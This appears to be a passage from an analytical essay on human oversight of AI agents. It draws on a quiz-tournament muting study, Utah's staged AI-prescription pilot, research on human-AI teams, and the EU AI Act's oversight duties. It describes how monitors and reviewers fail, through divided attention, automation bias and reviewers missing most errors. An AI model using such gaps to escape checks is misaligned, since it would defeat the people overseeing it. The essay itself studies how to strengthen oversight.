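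*AI, Take the Wheel* comes close to such a count. In one phase of the tournament, AI teammates could answer questions without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI between questions for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs alone, and they gained 79 per cent of what perfect muting would have given them. But 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal. Muting too early was less common but further from the ideal, on average almost ten questions too soon in a game of 20. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the ideal was calculated with full knowledge of how each AI would perform, while teams had to see a mistake before they could react to it. A quiz team can recover from a few wrong answers while it learns when to mute an AI, but a single mistake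 in a production database may do too much damage for its owner to learn the same way.

To interrupt an agent, an operator also has to be watching it, and many operators watch several at once. According to Infobae, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest. Divided attention seems to be why participants missed failures in the 1993 experiments on complacency.

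Designers can ask less of the operator by limiting what an agent can do. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. An agent that works on a copy of the database, without the password to the real one, has a much lower damage potential in Scharre's sense, even when no one is watching it. In auto mode, Claude Code also refuses some actions outright, such as sending secret data to an outside address, and a user who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command personally. However, someone has to set up limits for each new tool, and an agent without access to the real database can't repair it if it fails overnight.

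### Staged delegation in Utah

An organisation can also start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah began a trial of this kind on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

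By the rule of three, if physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate is probably below about 3 per cent, and if they find none in 500, it is probably below about 0.6 per cent. One error among the 500 would raise that limit to about 0.95 per cent. Even at an error rate of 0.6 per cent, the system would make 60 mistakes in 10,000 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that can stop the heart. The short list of treatments is therefore as important for safety as the reviews.

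These limits assume that the reviewing physician notices every error. A physician who notices only half of the errors has in effect reviewed half as many cases, so the limits double to 6 and 1.2 per cent. After 80 or 90 correct prescriptions in a row, the physician is in much the same position as a developer on the fiftieth permission request. Utah could measure the share of errors that physicians notice by mixing a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a patient.

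A clean record may also leave out the hard cases, as with the car that seldom meets a stopped vehicle. A complication that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 500. And if Nolla Health changes the underlying model at patient 400, the earlier cases are much weaker evidence about the new model.

After the 500th patient, the weekly sample has to reveal any deterioration. Suppose physicians check 20 cases a week and an update raises the error rate from 0.6 to 3 per cent. They would have a 46 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. But even at the old error rate, they would see at least one in 11 per cent of weeks, so a single error would be weak evidence of deterioration. The sample should be larger just after an update and can shrink again later.

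For the first 100 patients, the physician is in the loop and can stop a bad prescription. From then on, the review can only correct a bad prescription after the patient has it. A correction a few days later still helps somewhat with a skin treatment that people use for weeks, but the same schedule would suit a single-dose drug much less well.

### When people improve the result

Physicians who review an AI's prescriptions could also make them worse by changing good ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, small but statistically reliable.

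Behind this average, the results depended consistently on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the two together outperformed either alone, but when the AI did better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. In one experiment on telling birds apart, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. That judgement is the sorting problem in the earlier example of two types of case. Combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned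 creation. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no reliable difference.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the pattern holds, adding a person will now lower average performance more often than it did then. In the newer study *AI, Take the Wheel*, however, teams did better than either the people or the AIs alone, and in 5.5 per cent of cases they reached a correct answer that neither had proposed at first. With practice, their share of wrong answers fell from 28 per cent to 18 per cent. Conditions were more favourable than in most workplaces, because the players were experienced, they learned about each AI's weaknesses over several rounds, and the organisers had written questions on which people and machines would have different strengths.

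People are not good at telling whether a person and an AI system are working well together. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, but they took 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, and the result may no longer hold, but it is a reason to measure joint performance rather than rely on users' impressions.

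Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of resilience. Suppose a machine is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and a supervisor wrongly overrules 10 of its correct decisions and catches one of its 10 errors. Accuracy falls from 99 to 98.1 per cent. But if the error the supervisor catches would have done 50 units of harm, and every other error, including the supervisor's, does one unit, total harm falls from 59 units to 19, so the system is safer despite being less accurate. This depends on catching the serious error, and the meta-analysis did not set out to measure whether people catch rare and serious errors. The planted commands did test this for one kind of error, and most people let it through.

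### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent.

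Specifically, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

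These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 covers much of what human factors engineers would ask for. It addresses whether people understand the system, whether they trust it too much and whether they can intervene, and it requires that stopping the system leave it in a safe state. It does not explicitly require that people have enough time to act, or that they learn whether the system was right. A regulator could read both requirements into the word "effectively", since nobody can oversee a system effectively in two seconds or without learning of its mistakes.

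The clause on automation bias is the weakest. Training and instructions have not prevented automation bias in experiments, and the developers who knew of security incidents were no more careful. Requiring a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each missed 86 per cent of errors, as the testers did, and their misses were independent, about 75 per cent of errors would still get past both. In practice more would get through, because the reviewers would tend to overlook the same things and each might rely on the other.

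Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to use. They also let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the staff who operate the algorithms, which makes Elish's moral crumple zone part of the law.

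*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how firmly people associate a result with the person they deal with. In the experiment, 157 participants got a course schedule from a simulated academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule, but those who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less, and seeing the AI correct it did not make them trust the AI more. The study measured trust, not blame, and little was at stake. But if an adviser loses trust over an error that did no harm, an official who approves a machine's harmful decision can expect a worse reaction.

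Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. One objection is that this could delay useful systems for years while people go on making the same decisions by hand, often badly. The requirement could also leave people with nobody to appeal to in the meantime, if agencies dropped human review wherever they could not prove its worth. Someone refused a benefit may want a person to hear the case even if that does not make the decision more accurate.

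Part of Green's proposal would fit within the existing law, because a provider already has to show somehow that oversight is effective. Planting errors, as in the experiment with planted commands, would be a cheap way to do this. A bank could insert known errors into a credit system's recommendations, see how many its reviewers catch after a week and after six months, and tell them what they missed. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted errors give reviewers feedback on outcomes that their work seldom provides, and make errors common enough to be worth looking for. However, this method only measures how well reviewers catch the errors that someone thought to plant.
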